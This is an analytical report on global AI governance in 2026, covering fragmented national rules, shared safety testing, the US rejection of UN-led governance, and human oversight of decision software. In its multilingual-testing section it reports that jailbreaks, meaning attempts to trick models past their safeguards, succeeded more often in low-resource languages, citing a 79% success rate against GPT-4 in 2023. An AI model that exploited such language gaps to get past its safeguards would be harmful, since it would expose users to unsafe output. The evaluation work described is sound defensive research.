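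The European Union's AI Act will also normally allow 15 days for reporting a serious incident with a high-risk system. The deadline matches California's, but the two rules are not harmonized, because they cover different systems. The European rule covers products in sensitive uses such as health care and hiring, however simple the model inside them, while California's covers the most powerful models, whatever people use them for.

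China and India differ from both. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and produce output that respects "core socialist values". India has relied more on guidance. Ajay Sood, the government's scientific adviser, told the side event that India's national AI framework was "not the regulatory framework".

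Better science could settle some of these differences. Officials in California and New York could compare a few years of incident reports to find out which state's deadline produces more useful ones. But an accurate test of a chatbot's answers about the Chinese Communist Party would only help China enforce its rule on such answers, and would give a European government no reason to adopt that rule.

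The Panel is more pessimistic in the United Nations' Preliminary Report than these examples suggest. It writes that some countries have introduced AI laws with "fundamentally contradictory rules and compliance costs", and that governments have no comparable evaluation standards. But it adds that "fragmentation is not fate". The European Union partly supports that view, since a company that meets the AI Act's requirements can sell in all 27 member states. However, those states share a law and a court to enforce it, which is much more than Guterres proposed.

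The two American laws probably wouldn't apply to his start-up. New York's covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's covers only those that train the very largest models. A small company with a medical chatbot faces more regulatory risk from five health ministries than from these widely reported AI laws.

### Higher costs

Higher costs are the best supported of the three harms Guterres predicted from a patchwork of rules, although the evidence comes from within one country. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) used the full text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of its rules, to measure how often several federal agencies oversee the same issue. Companies facing more of this overlap had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Fewer new firms entered the affected industries, and small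 firms were more likely to leave them.

The finding about small firms supports Guterres's choice of a start-up as his example. But Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that inconsistency between agencies caused more of the harm than repetition did. A shared test mainly removes repetition. The start-up would still face one limit of 3% and another of 5%, so if the American pattern holds between countries, shared tests would address the smaller part of the problem.

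It may not hold, because an American company can't ignore a federal agency, while the start-up can decide not to sell in Brazil. Part of the harm from fragmentation between countries is therefore that companies miss sales, which don't show up in their accounts, and patients in Brazil never get to use the product.

Overlapping rules may also make it harder to sell a company. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* found that firms under more fragmented regulation had higher overheads, and that analysts disagreed more about their future earnings. A buyer who cannot work out what a firm is worth may walk away. This matters to start-ups, whose investors often hope to get their money back by selling to a larger company. The study found a correlation, though, and firms in complicated businesses may both have more regulators and be harder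 for analysts to understand.

### Weaker safety

In the United Nations' report, the Panel makes the usual safety argument for shared standards, that they could prevent a race to the bottom in which companies and countries compete by cutting precautions. For example, a government might try to attract AI investment with laxer rules than its neighbor's, and the neighbor might then loosen its own.

Different rules can also raise standards. If the start-up improves its chatbot to meet the 3% limit and sells that version everywhere, patients in the laxer countries get a safer product than their own law requires. If the five governments had negotiated a common limit, they might have settled on 5%, and patients in the strict countries would have been worse off.

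Whether a company follows the strictest country's rules everywhere depends partly on how hard it is to make two versions of its product. A carmaker may find it cheaper to build every car to the strictest standard. A software company can easily switch off a safeguard in one country, so strict foreign rules may improve safety less for AI than for cars. Research has not yet settled how often AI companies remove safeguards this way, and the claim that fragmentation weakens safety remains a reasonable guess.

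A better argument for Guterres's position is that countries can miss one another's warnings. If a medical chatbot starts giving dangerous advice after an update, a report in California does little for patients in Kenya unless someone passes it on. To share such warnings, governments need to use the same terms for the same kinds of failure and let one another read the reports, but they don't need identical rules.

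### Wider divides

The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A country without its own laboratory can't run the $200,000 test, so it may have to accept a foreign result or have none.

Shared tests would help such a country but also make it dependent on whoever writes them. The Panel warns that a country can gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and its fit with local needs. Guterres mentioned only the danger that fragmentation can widen the gap between countries by keeping products out, but a common test can also widen it by locking in other people's priorities.

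### Whether safety travels

Five months later, the Preliminary Report from Guterres's own Panel cast doubt on the claim that safety can travel with the technology. According to the Panel, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text to train on than in English. Safeguards may also miss local kinds of misuse. For example, a scam in East Africa might involve mobile money and a local language, which a safety test designed around American bank accounts would not cover.

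In early 2025, government institutes from nine members of an international testing network jointly tested two models with harmful and harmless requests in ten languages, from French to Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with the widest gaps at about 10 to 15%. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, particularly in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

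Contrary to expectation, English did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best of them by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. A start-up that tests its product only in Hindi could therefore find it less safe in English.

In a smaller experiment that found a sharper contrast, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), an open model from Meta received the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. It gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. Software did the translation and scoring, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, so the rates for individual languages are unreliable. The overall difference is too large to be due to chance, but Gaikwad acknowledges that bad translations or scoring mistakes may account for some of it.

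Both studies used models that were well behind the best by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Gaikwad notes that in 2023 researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by using neglected languages. That work used a different model and different prompts, so the fall from 79% to 9% does not measure progress, though it is consistent with companies having fixed some of the problem. The Panel reports that the performance gap between dominant and neglected languages is not narrowing.

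For a medical chatbot, a mistranslation may be more dangerous than a missing safeguard. The Panel describes machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" and told patients their intravenous antibiotics were insecticides. It also reports that an assistant in one country's national health app was right in 93% of first consultations, compared with 85% for a comparable foreign product. The foreign product could have scored excellently in tests at home and still been less accurate for patients in the country with the app.

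The Panel concludes that testers have to evaluate the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, surroundings and users. The same chatbot is safer in a town where a nurse reviews its advice than in a village where nobody does. A laboratory in New Delhi can test how the model answers 500 questions, but not whether a patient in rural Brazil can reach the hospital it recommends.

### Tests that depend on language and law

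The tests also don't transfer perfectly between languages. In the joint exercise, a third AI model judged the answers and people then checked its verdicts. They disagreed with the model on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. One common mistake was approving an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. A start-up relying on an automatic judge that misjudged one answer in seven could not tell an error rate of 3% from one of 5%.

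Local law can also determine the right answer to a test question. One request, involving T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, was meant to catch models that help people infringe copyright. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright had expired in 2016. Helping with the poem was therefore legal, so the request could not show whether a model would help with infringement. The same request still works in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death. Guterres hoped to find common ground in measurement, but the usefulness of this test depended on which country's law applied.

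A single universal certificate looks unrealistic given these problems, but they don't justify five complete tests. The start-up could test the model's medical knowledge once, then have it checked in each new market for local language, law and conditions. With the earlier numbers, this would cost $600,000 instead of $1.2 million. Some local checks could be even cheaper, since Gaikwad's experiment took about two hours on a personal computer. A check like that would find only the more obvious failures, but those are still worth finding before patients are exposed to them.

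### The case for different rules

Some differences between countries are worth keeping. Swaminathan's admission that some of the WHO's pandemic advice had suited only rich countries illustrates the risk of everyone following a single standard. Gaikwad gives a medical example in which such an error lasted for decades.

Pulse oximeters clip onto a fingertip and estimate blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal. Researchers had described the problem in 2005, but nobody had fixed it. The devices had passed a test that was valid for light-skinned people, and hospitals that trusted the result used them on patients for whom they were less accurate. A regulator in Lagos that insisted on local calibration might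 have caught the error.

Gaikwad concludes that automated AI safety testing is good at searching a list of known harms but rarely finds harms outside it. To find those, testers need people who know the places where the product will be used. Countries that run their own tests supply such people, but a single committee may not.

Governments can also try different rules and copy what works. If New York's 72-hour deadline produces hasty, useless reports, other states can choose 15 days. This only works if somebody checks the results, which the Panel found people rarely do. States also need to count incidents in the same way to tell which rule did better, so shared terms and measurements are useful to people who want the rules to stay different.

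The obvious danger of local tests is protectionism. A government can write a test that its own companies find easy and foreign ones find expensive, then defend it as a matter of culture. One way to distinguish a protectionist test from a useful one is to ask whether it has ever caught a fault that the shared test missed. The check on Tigrinya translations would easily meet that standard.

### What standards bodies and governments have built

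The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a joint committee for AI, SC 42. Its standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines common terms, and ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organization should manage its use of AI. A company can obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, and in 2025 the two bodies published requirements for the auditors who issue it. The requirements are progress toward acceptance because they give a buyer abroad a reason to trust the auditor. But the certificate covers only the company's procedures, so a company with excellent procedures could still have a chatbot that gives bad advice in 4% of cases.

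Governments have done more work on testing AI models directly. In November 2024 several of them founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that study and test advanced AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network dropped "safety" from its name and made measurement its focus.

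The network has published three joint exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024, and the multilingual test followed in February 2025. The third, in July 2025, examined AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how the institutes tested them for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The United States took part in the first two exercises but not the third. By November 2026 the network had published no later exercise.

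It has published advice, however. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared in July, tells independent testers how to choose an existing test, run it and look for errors. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments, which is sensible after the experience with Japanese and Telugu. Testers should score every model the same way, but they may adjust the questions to get the best performance from a particular model. Two competent laboratories could therefore follow the advice and report different results for the same chatbot.

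The document also covers less than a regulator would need. It leaves out tests of AI agents, deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also describes the interpretation of results as "not in scope". There may have been good reason to start with the easier part, and ten governments did agree on it. But a regulator mostly wants to know what a score means, and the document gives no guidance on whether 4%, for example, is good enough.

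### Who controls the joint tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the records of the three exercises to find out who did what. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya, the only African member, began by reviewing answers in Kiswahili. By the third exercise it was writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and was one of only two members outside the leadership to contribute any. The records do not show Kenya running a model itself.

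Money alone doesn't seem to explain why Kenya never ran a model, since Canada didn't either, while Australia, France and South Korea did. Adan and colleagues conclude that the division comes from how the network organizes the work, but they admit that the documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Automatic scoring of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice those errors had the least control over the scoring tools.

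This weakens the case for acceptance from a poorer country's point of view. Kenya can help write the questions, but if it cannot rerun the test, it has to trust the result. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of each exercise. That would make the exercises slower and more expensive, though the added expense would probably be less than the cost of each country building a complete testing program alone.

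Teo said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) aimed to develop a set of AI safety benchmarks reflecting the region's own concerns. Researchers had already produced a safety benchmark for the region's languages and cultures, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025). Regional benchmarks could serve as the local check in the start-up example, provided that governments elsewhere know how to interpret the results, though they might look like more fragmentation.

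India is not on the network's list of members. The institutes tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institution among them, and Guterres's start-up would begin in a country that has no vote on the methods. Even if India joined, that would not get the start-up's chatbot into a foreign market, because most of the institutes do research and testing and cannot make a health ministry accept a result. The network has begun work on shared methods, but governments would have to use their laws to get a regulator in one country to rely on a laboratory in another, which is what would save the start-up the $800,000.

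## The United States' rejection of global AI governance

Any agreement to accept foreign test results would be much less useful without the United States, where most of the companies behind the leading AI models are headquartered. On the day Guterres spoke, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported the two men's remarks together, but Kratsios did not mention Guterres or the Panel, and the only UN forum he named was the Global Dialogue.

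Most of Michael Kratsios's speech promoted American AI. In the official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that "the gold standard in AI is made in America" and that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. He invited other countries to build on the American AI stack, meaning the chips, data centers, models and software that together deliver an AI service. He spent only a few paragraphs on global governance and gave four reasons for rejecting it.

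### Governance must be local

Kratsios said that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. The miscalibrated pulse oximeters and the faulty Tigrinya translations are good evidence that it has to serve those needs. A local government is more likely to notice such errors, and in a democracy the people it fails can vote it out, which they can't do with a UN committee.

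The second half doesn't follow, because a local government can't control everything that affects local people. According to Kratsios, a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, and more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. Kenya's parliament can ban a chatbot, but it has little influence over how a company in California trains one, or over a criminal abroad who uses one to attack a Kenyan hospital.

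Kratsios also wants Congress to write a national framework, although people in California and New York have particular needs too, and their states have already set different deadlines for reporting AI accidents. Anyone who prefers one American rule to 50 has accepted, on a smaller scale, Guterres's argument about fragmentation. Kratsios could reply that Americans elect Congress and have courts to enforce its laws, while the world has no equivalent. That is a better argument against binding global rules than the claim that governance must be local.

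### Symbolic efforts and self-determination

Kratsios advised governments against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". On this view, an international body achieves nothing unless it can compel compliance, but that power takes decisions away from the people who have to live with them.

Earlier AI summits had produced vague promises. Many UN members are autocracies, so a binding UN vote could subject Americans to rules written partly by unelected governments. Kratsios warned that policies made in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control". China's security assessments for chatbots show that a government can use a safety test to control speech. Voluntary standards can also become mandatory in practice, because once insurers and large customers ask for a certificate, a company has little choice but to get one,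 even though no legislature voted to require it.

But some bodies are useful without being able to compel anyone. National weather services share measurements through the World Meteorological Organization, which gives every country better forecasts without obliging it to act on them. The Panel is not even meant to recommend policy, and its report can inform ministers without limiting their choices.

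Countries can also lose self-determination to a supplier. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", as Nolan reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Mensch sells an alternative to American models, so he has an interest in saying this. Kratsios's answer was that American companies would build infrastructure for other countries to own: "They build it; it's yours." Owning the data center is valuable, but most of the replacement chips and model updates it will need would still come from America.

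### Incumbents and poorer countries

Kratsios also said that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. This argument concerns the people Guterres most wants to help.

If safety paperwork costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with $2 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the paperwork, while a start-up with $4 million in revenue spends half. The large company may even welcome the rule because it keeps competitors out. Delay also does more harm to people who have fewer alternatives. If a diagnostic program arrives a year late, a patient in a rich city can see a doctor in the meantime, but a patient in a village without a doctor may get no diagnosis.

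Legislators can exempt small firms from safety rules, however, as New York did in its RAISE Act. At the frontier, high spending protects incumbents more than safety rules do. Even a newcomer with no compliance paperwork would have to compete with four companies that plan to spend nearly $700 billion in a year.

Kratsios undermined his own argument about developing countries later in the speech. He said that rich countries have adoption problems similar to America's, and that developing countries face two additional barriers, a lack of financing and technical skill. He announced new financing programs and a corps of technical volunteers to address both. These are sensible remedies, but neither barrier results from UN forums focusing too much on risk.

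He also did not say which risks he considers speculative. He presumably takes the risks to children seriously, since he wants American law to protect them from AI. Those risks were among the problems Guterres hoped science would identify early.

### An atmosphere of fear

Kratsios also complained that forums such as the Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said could have been a foundation for abundance but had been abandoned for decades. Nuclear power is a good example of the harm fear can do, because countries that gave up on reactors burned more coal and gas than they otherwise would have, and the air pollution killed people.

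Guterres later used nuclear energy to argue the opposite. At the Geneva opening, he listed it with aviation and medicine among the technologies people trust most, and said they earned that trust because their makers had to answer for them (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*, transcript). Both men left out history that weakened their arguments. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to frighten the public, so better safety might have helped the industry. But strict regulation did not win everyone back, and it helped make new reactors slow and expensive to build.

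The complaint was premature in February, since the Global Dialogue had not yet held its first full session, but it was fairer by July. Guterres told the delegates in Geneva that an experiment was under way on their societies "without a plan and without consent", and said no child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI. In the same speech, however, he said that AI could help poorer countries develop much faster and called it a possible "great equalizer".

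### Evidence, coordination and binding rules

"Global governance" can mean anything from a shared report to a world regulator, and Kratsios did not say where his objection began.

| Form of cooperation | Did Guterres ask for it in February? | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence, such as the Panel's reports | Yes | Voted against appointing the Panel's members |
| Voluntary coordination, such as common tests | Yes | Signed the New Delhi Declaration and started its own standards project |
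| Binding rules, such as a treaty with a global regulator | No | Rejected them |

Kratsios objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control", which Guterres hadn't proposed. In that respect the two men were talking past each other.

American officials had some reason to suspect that more would follow. In Geneva, Guterres said that AI systems with global reach "must meet standards worthy of global trust", which sounds like more than voluntary coordination, and he asked for international law to ban weapons that kill without human control. But a government can accept a scientific report and reject a later treaty, as most have done at some point with the climate panel.

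The US administration seems to care more about who runs a project than about how binding it is. It opposed a UN panel that cannot bind anyone while promoting its own standards and alliances. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that the White House saw "potential benefits" in working with international partners on some issues, and that talks with allies were continuing.

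That same month Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic growth, made the positive case for the American approach. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that the measure of sovereignty is the ability "to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", not the ability to recreate today's technology at home. He has a point, because a country that spends its whole budget copying last year's chips will have little left for anything new. But contributing to breakthroughs does not prevent a country from also reading a UN report about their risks.

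### Brake or accelerator

Guterres had said that science-led governance was "not a brake on progress". Kratsios partly agreed. He called adoption the critical bottleneck for AI and said the two main obstacles to it in the United States were a lack of public trust and companies' uncertainty about the rules. He said that frameworks to safeguard the public interest, including regulatory ones, were necessary to earn trust. To reduce uncertainty, he wanted to update existing rules for particular sectors and uses, so that companies could predict future rules from current ones.

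The EU's delegate, Roberto Viola, made a similar argument in Geneva. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he said there would be "no adoption without trust in the technology" and that industry wanted that trust. He and Kratsios agree that some rules can speed up adoption, but the EU and Kratsios disagree about who should write them and how broad they should be. The EU has written one risk-based law for its whole market, whereas Kratsios prefers to adapt the rules of each sector.

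Kratsios also announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which resembles what Guterres had asked for. Under it, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology will help develop "interoperable and secure standards" for AI agents. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents this as a way to give the public confidence in the technology. Kratsios wants industry to lead, whereas Guterres wanted such standards to rest on shared science. If most countries adopt the American stack, its standards will become global without a vote, even though Kratsios promised that America would not impose global standards.

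Rules can slow adoption or speed it up. Suppose 100 hospitals are considering a program that reads scans, and 30 would buy it if there were no special rules. A safety requirement raises the price, so five of the 30 drop out. If the requirement reassures 15 of the other hospitals, sales rise to 40, but if it reassures only three, they fall to 28. Guterres's phrase is true only in the first case.

Neither Kratsios nor Viola cited any measurements, and the Panel had found that people rarely measure what AI rules achieve. The indirect evidence is mixed. Guterres said in Geneva that AI took two years to reach a billion people, compared with 15 for the internet. Few AI laws were in force during those two years, so a large part of the public evidently tried the technology without waiting for regulation. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe risks very little. Clear rules probably matter more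 to a hospital that relies on software to read its scans and may end up in court as a result.

Joëlle Barral, a member of the Panel, told the Geneva meeting that diagnostic AI built for a specific task already fits existing medical regulation (United Nations transcript). The eye-screening program in India used this kind of AI. It suggests that strict rules don't have to prevent wide use, and it supports Kratsios's preference for adapting each sector's rules. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that inconsistency between agencies did more harm than repetition. This supports Kratsios's demand for clarity, though their data covered American regulation in general, not AI.

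Rules may also matter less than both men assumed. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists governance as one of five foundations companies need for AI to spread, alongside infrastructure, skills, data and innovation. For example, a clinic without reliable electricity won't adopt a diagnostic program, no matter how clear the law is.

### The vote on the Panel's members

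The United States did not oppose the Panel at every stage. No country requested a vote when the General Assembly created it in August 2025. The American delegation was willing to stand alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that it requested a vote on an unrelated text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and lost by 114 to 1. A month later, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States spoke against the UN's plans for AI at a Security Council debate on the eve of the Global Dialogue's launch.

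On 12 February 2026, eight days before Guterres's speech, the United States requested a recorded vote on the 40 proposed members, two of whom were American. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote, perhaps only because their delegates were absent. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, according to an AP report in The Republic.

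The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports the American representative's reasons. "With sovereignty in mind", she objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying "to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

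The Panel can't regulate anything, so the part of the US objection about regulation doesn't apply to it. In Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, answered the part about the UN's mandate by quoting the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate in solving international problems of an economic, social, cultural or humanitarian kind. AI clearly causes some of these problems, and it also affects human rights, which the American representative had counted among the UN's core missions. The Charter therefore allows the UN to study AI, but this doesn't show that the UN is good at it, and a skeptic could still point to the agencies that compete for money and responsibilities.

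Developing countries also invoked sovereignty to argue for more UN involvement. When the Assembly created the Panel, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc. He named sovereignty, equity and transparency as principles and asked for the full inclusion of developing countries in shaping AI governance (United Nations). At the vote in February, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the bloc, regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated the bloc's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks". The UN may be the only place where a country without an AI industry can use its sovereignty to influence AI.

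### The New Delhi Declaration

The day after Kratsios's speech, the United States endorsed the summit's closing document, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. China also endorsed it. Nolan counted 88 endorsing countries and international organizations. In March, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) put the number at 91 besides the United States, perhaps because more had signed by then.

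The non-binding declaration calls for wider access to AI, more use of it in health care and education, ethical safeguards and transparency. It describes "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a foundation for trust and for the benefits of the technology, which is close to what Guterres and Kratsios had said. Nolan found its operational details thin and noted that it avoided addressing the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few countries and companies.

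The declaration looks like one of the "purely symbolic" efforts Kratsios had warned against. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement the previous year, and Brookings reads the change as a sign that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation, even though it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. A less flattering explanation, which may also be true, is that the declaration required nothing of the Americans and pleased a host they wanted on their side. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips.

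India didn't choose between the two approaches. It gave Guterres a platform and promoted a declaration built on voluntary frameworks while joining the American alliance. In June its delegate asked the Panel to give equal attention to AI's benefits. This was a milder version of the American complaint, but India wanted the Panel to do its work.

Leading AI developers at the summit agreed to publish anonymized findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages. This promise may prove more useful than the declaration. It would provide shared evidence, the most basic thing Guterres wanted, though the companies will decide what to share. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained to Nolan that people had discussed child safety and loss of control urgently in the corridors, but that neither appeared in the official outcome.

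### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue opened eleven days after Helberg had again rejected a global framework on Washington's behalf. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, 163 delegations and over 60 ministers. The 4,200 figure may count registrations, since Gill said at the opening that more than 4,000 people had registered. On either count, Guterres exaggerated when he said that 193 nations were stepping through the door together.

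China presented itself as the UN's defender. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to remain the "main channel" for AI governance and to concentrate on building countries' abilities. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. Kratsios had defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology". Each definition suits its own country's exporters, because American companies gain if countries want the best available products and Chinese companies gain if nobody can press countries to avoid theirs.

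China also gave up little by supporting the UN, since the Global Dialogue can't force it to do anything. Still, its support made it easy to look cooperative while the United States objected. In late September, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) still described Washington as against global controls and Beijing as open to international oversight within the UN.

The countries that supported the UN process wanted different things from it. Viola, speaking for the EU, asked for a "factual baseline" from an independent Panel and described Europe's approach as grounded in human rights law. He admitted that governments were making decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and that the EU did not know everything. EJIL: Talk! points out that the statement from the Group of 77 and China never mentioned human rights, dignity or freedom. Access to the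 technology came up repeatedly across the statements.

This brings the developing countries closer to Kratsios than the vote in February would suggest. He had offered them the financing and technical help that they also ask the UN for. They may well accept both. But a country with only one supplier has little power to set terms, and one reason to keep the UN involved is that it gives them some bargaining power with Washington and Beijing.

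The meeting produced no agreement, and its organizers had not promised one. In September the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit.
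- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of AI's development and use.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The last point contradicts the American position most directly, but the co-chairs were describing what they had heard, and no government has to accept their description. Kratsios could fairly call this symbolic. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes substantive agreement harder.

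The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the new co-chairs are expected to work toward common understandings on priority subjects. They were preparing a roadmap in November, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Children's safety looks like the easiest place to start, since Guterres, the EU and Kratsios have all asked for it.

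### Talks between Washington and Beijing

While rejecting global governance, the United States began to discuss AI with China, its main rival. In September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during talks on trade and the economy, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. After a summit that month, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

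Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This is very close to what Guterres had asked for in New Delhi.

These talks are consistent with Kratsios's speech, because two governments that negotiate directly keep their sovereignty, need no new bureaucracy and can walk away. They may also achieve more than a meeting of 163 delegations because, by Nolan's figure, the two countries control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. If both agreed to hold back a dangerous kind of model, their agreement would cover most of the computing power that could train one.

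The drawback of such a deal is that everyone else would live under guardrails they had no part in writing. Before the Geneva meeting, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Global Dialogue, worried that the concentration of frontier developers in two countries left the others "with a lot of questions" (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). Bengio told Nolan in February that he did not want two hegemons each controlling part of the world. Kratsios's principle that governance should serve particular people in particular places also gives a Kenyan or a Brazilian good reason to object.

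Even a deal between two countries needs some shared evidence. American and Chinese officials can't use a channel for AI incidents until they agree on what counts as an incident, and neither government can rely on a joint guardrail unless it can check that the other's models comply with it.

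## Human oversight in justice, health care and credit

A promise to keep AI under human control means little until someone can check whether the people in control affect the decisions. In justice, health care and credit, the three fields Guterres named, software already advises the people who make decisions, and researchers and courts have closely examined how those people use the advice.

### Four separate demands

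Guterres asked for oversight, accountability, explanations and a way to challenge decisions. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan to a nurse.

- Oversight means that a loan officer can understand, question, change or stop the refusal.
- Accountability means that somebody has to answer for a wrong refusal, for example by correcting it and paying compensation.
- An explanation tells the nurse why the bank refused her.
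- A challenge makes somebody reconsider, with the power to reverse the decision.

A bank can provide any of these without the others. A fully automated lender might explain its refusal very well, while a conscientious loan officer might spend an hour on the nurse's application and never tell the nurse anything.

They also give power to different people. The bank employs the loan officer and sets her targets, whereas the nurse starts a challenge herself. The nurse may know something the bank doesn't, for example that a debt on her file belongs to another woman with the same name. But people can only challenge decisions they know about. A patient whose doctor missed a tumor may not find out until it has spread, so health care depends more on catching mistakes beforehand.

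### What a reviewer needs

A loan officer who accepts all of an AI system's recommendations still satisfies a rule that a person must make the decision. To review those recommendations effectively, she needs information, competence, time, authority and a reason to disagree.

A loan officer who sees only the software's score has nothing to check it against. She needs the application, the main factors behind the score, and some idea of where the software tends to go wrong. She also needs to know enough about lending to form her own opinion, and she must be able to act on it without asking a manager for permission.

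If five officers share 10,000 applications over 20 working days, each handles 100 a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than five minutes per application, even without breaks.

Employers often overlook whether staff have a reason to disagree with the software. If a bank makes loan officers justify every decision that departs from the software's recommendation but never asks why they agreed, agreeing is safer for them. This reinforces automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

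### Judges and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person may go home until the trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which uses the person's age and record to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit a crime in the meantime.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomized trial of one such score, the Public Safety Assessment. The judge made every decision but saw the score in only some cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analyzed almost 1,900 of these cases and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how the arrested people behaved afterwards. Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others later found that the score's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

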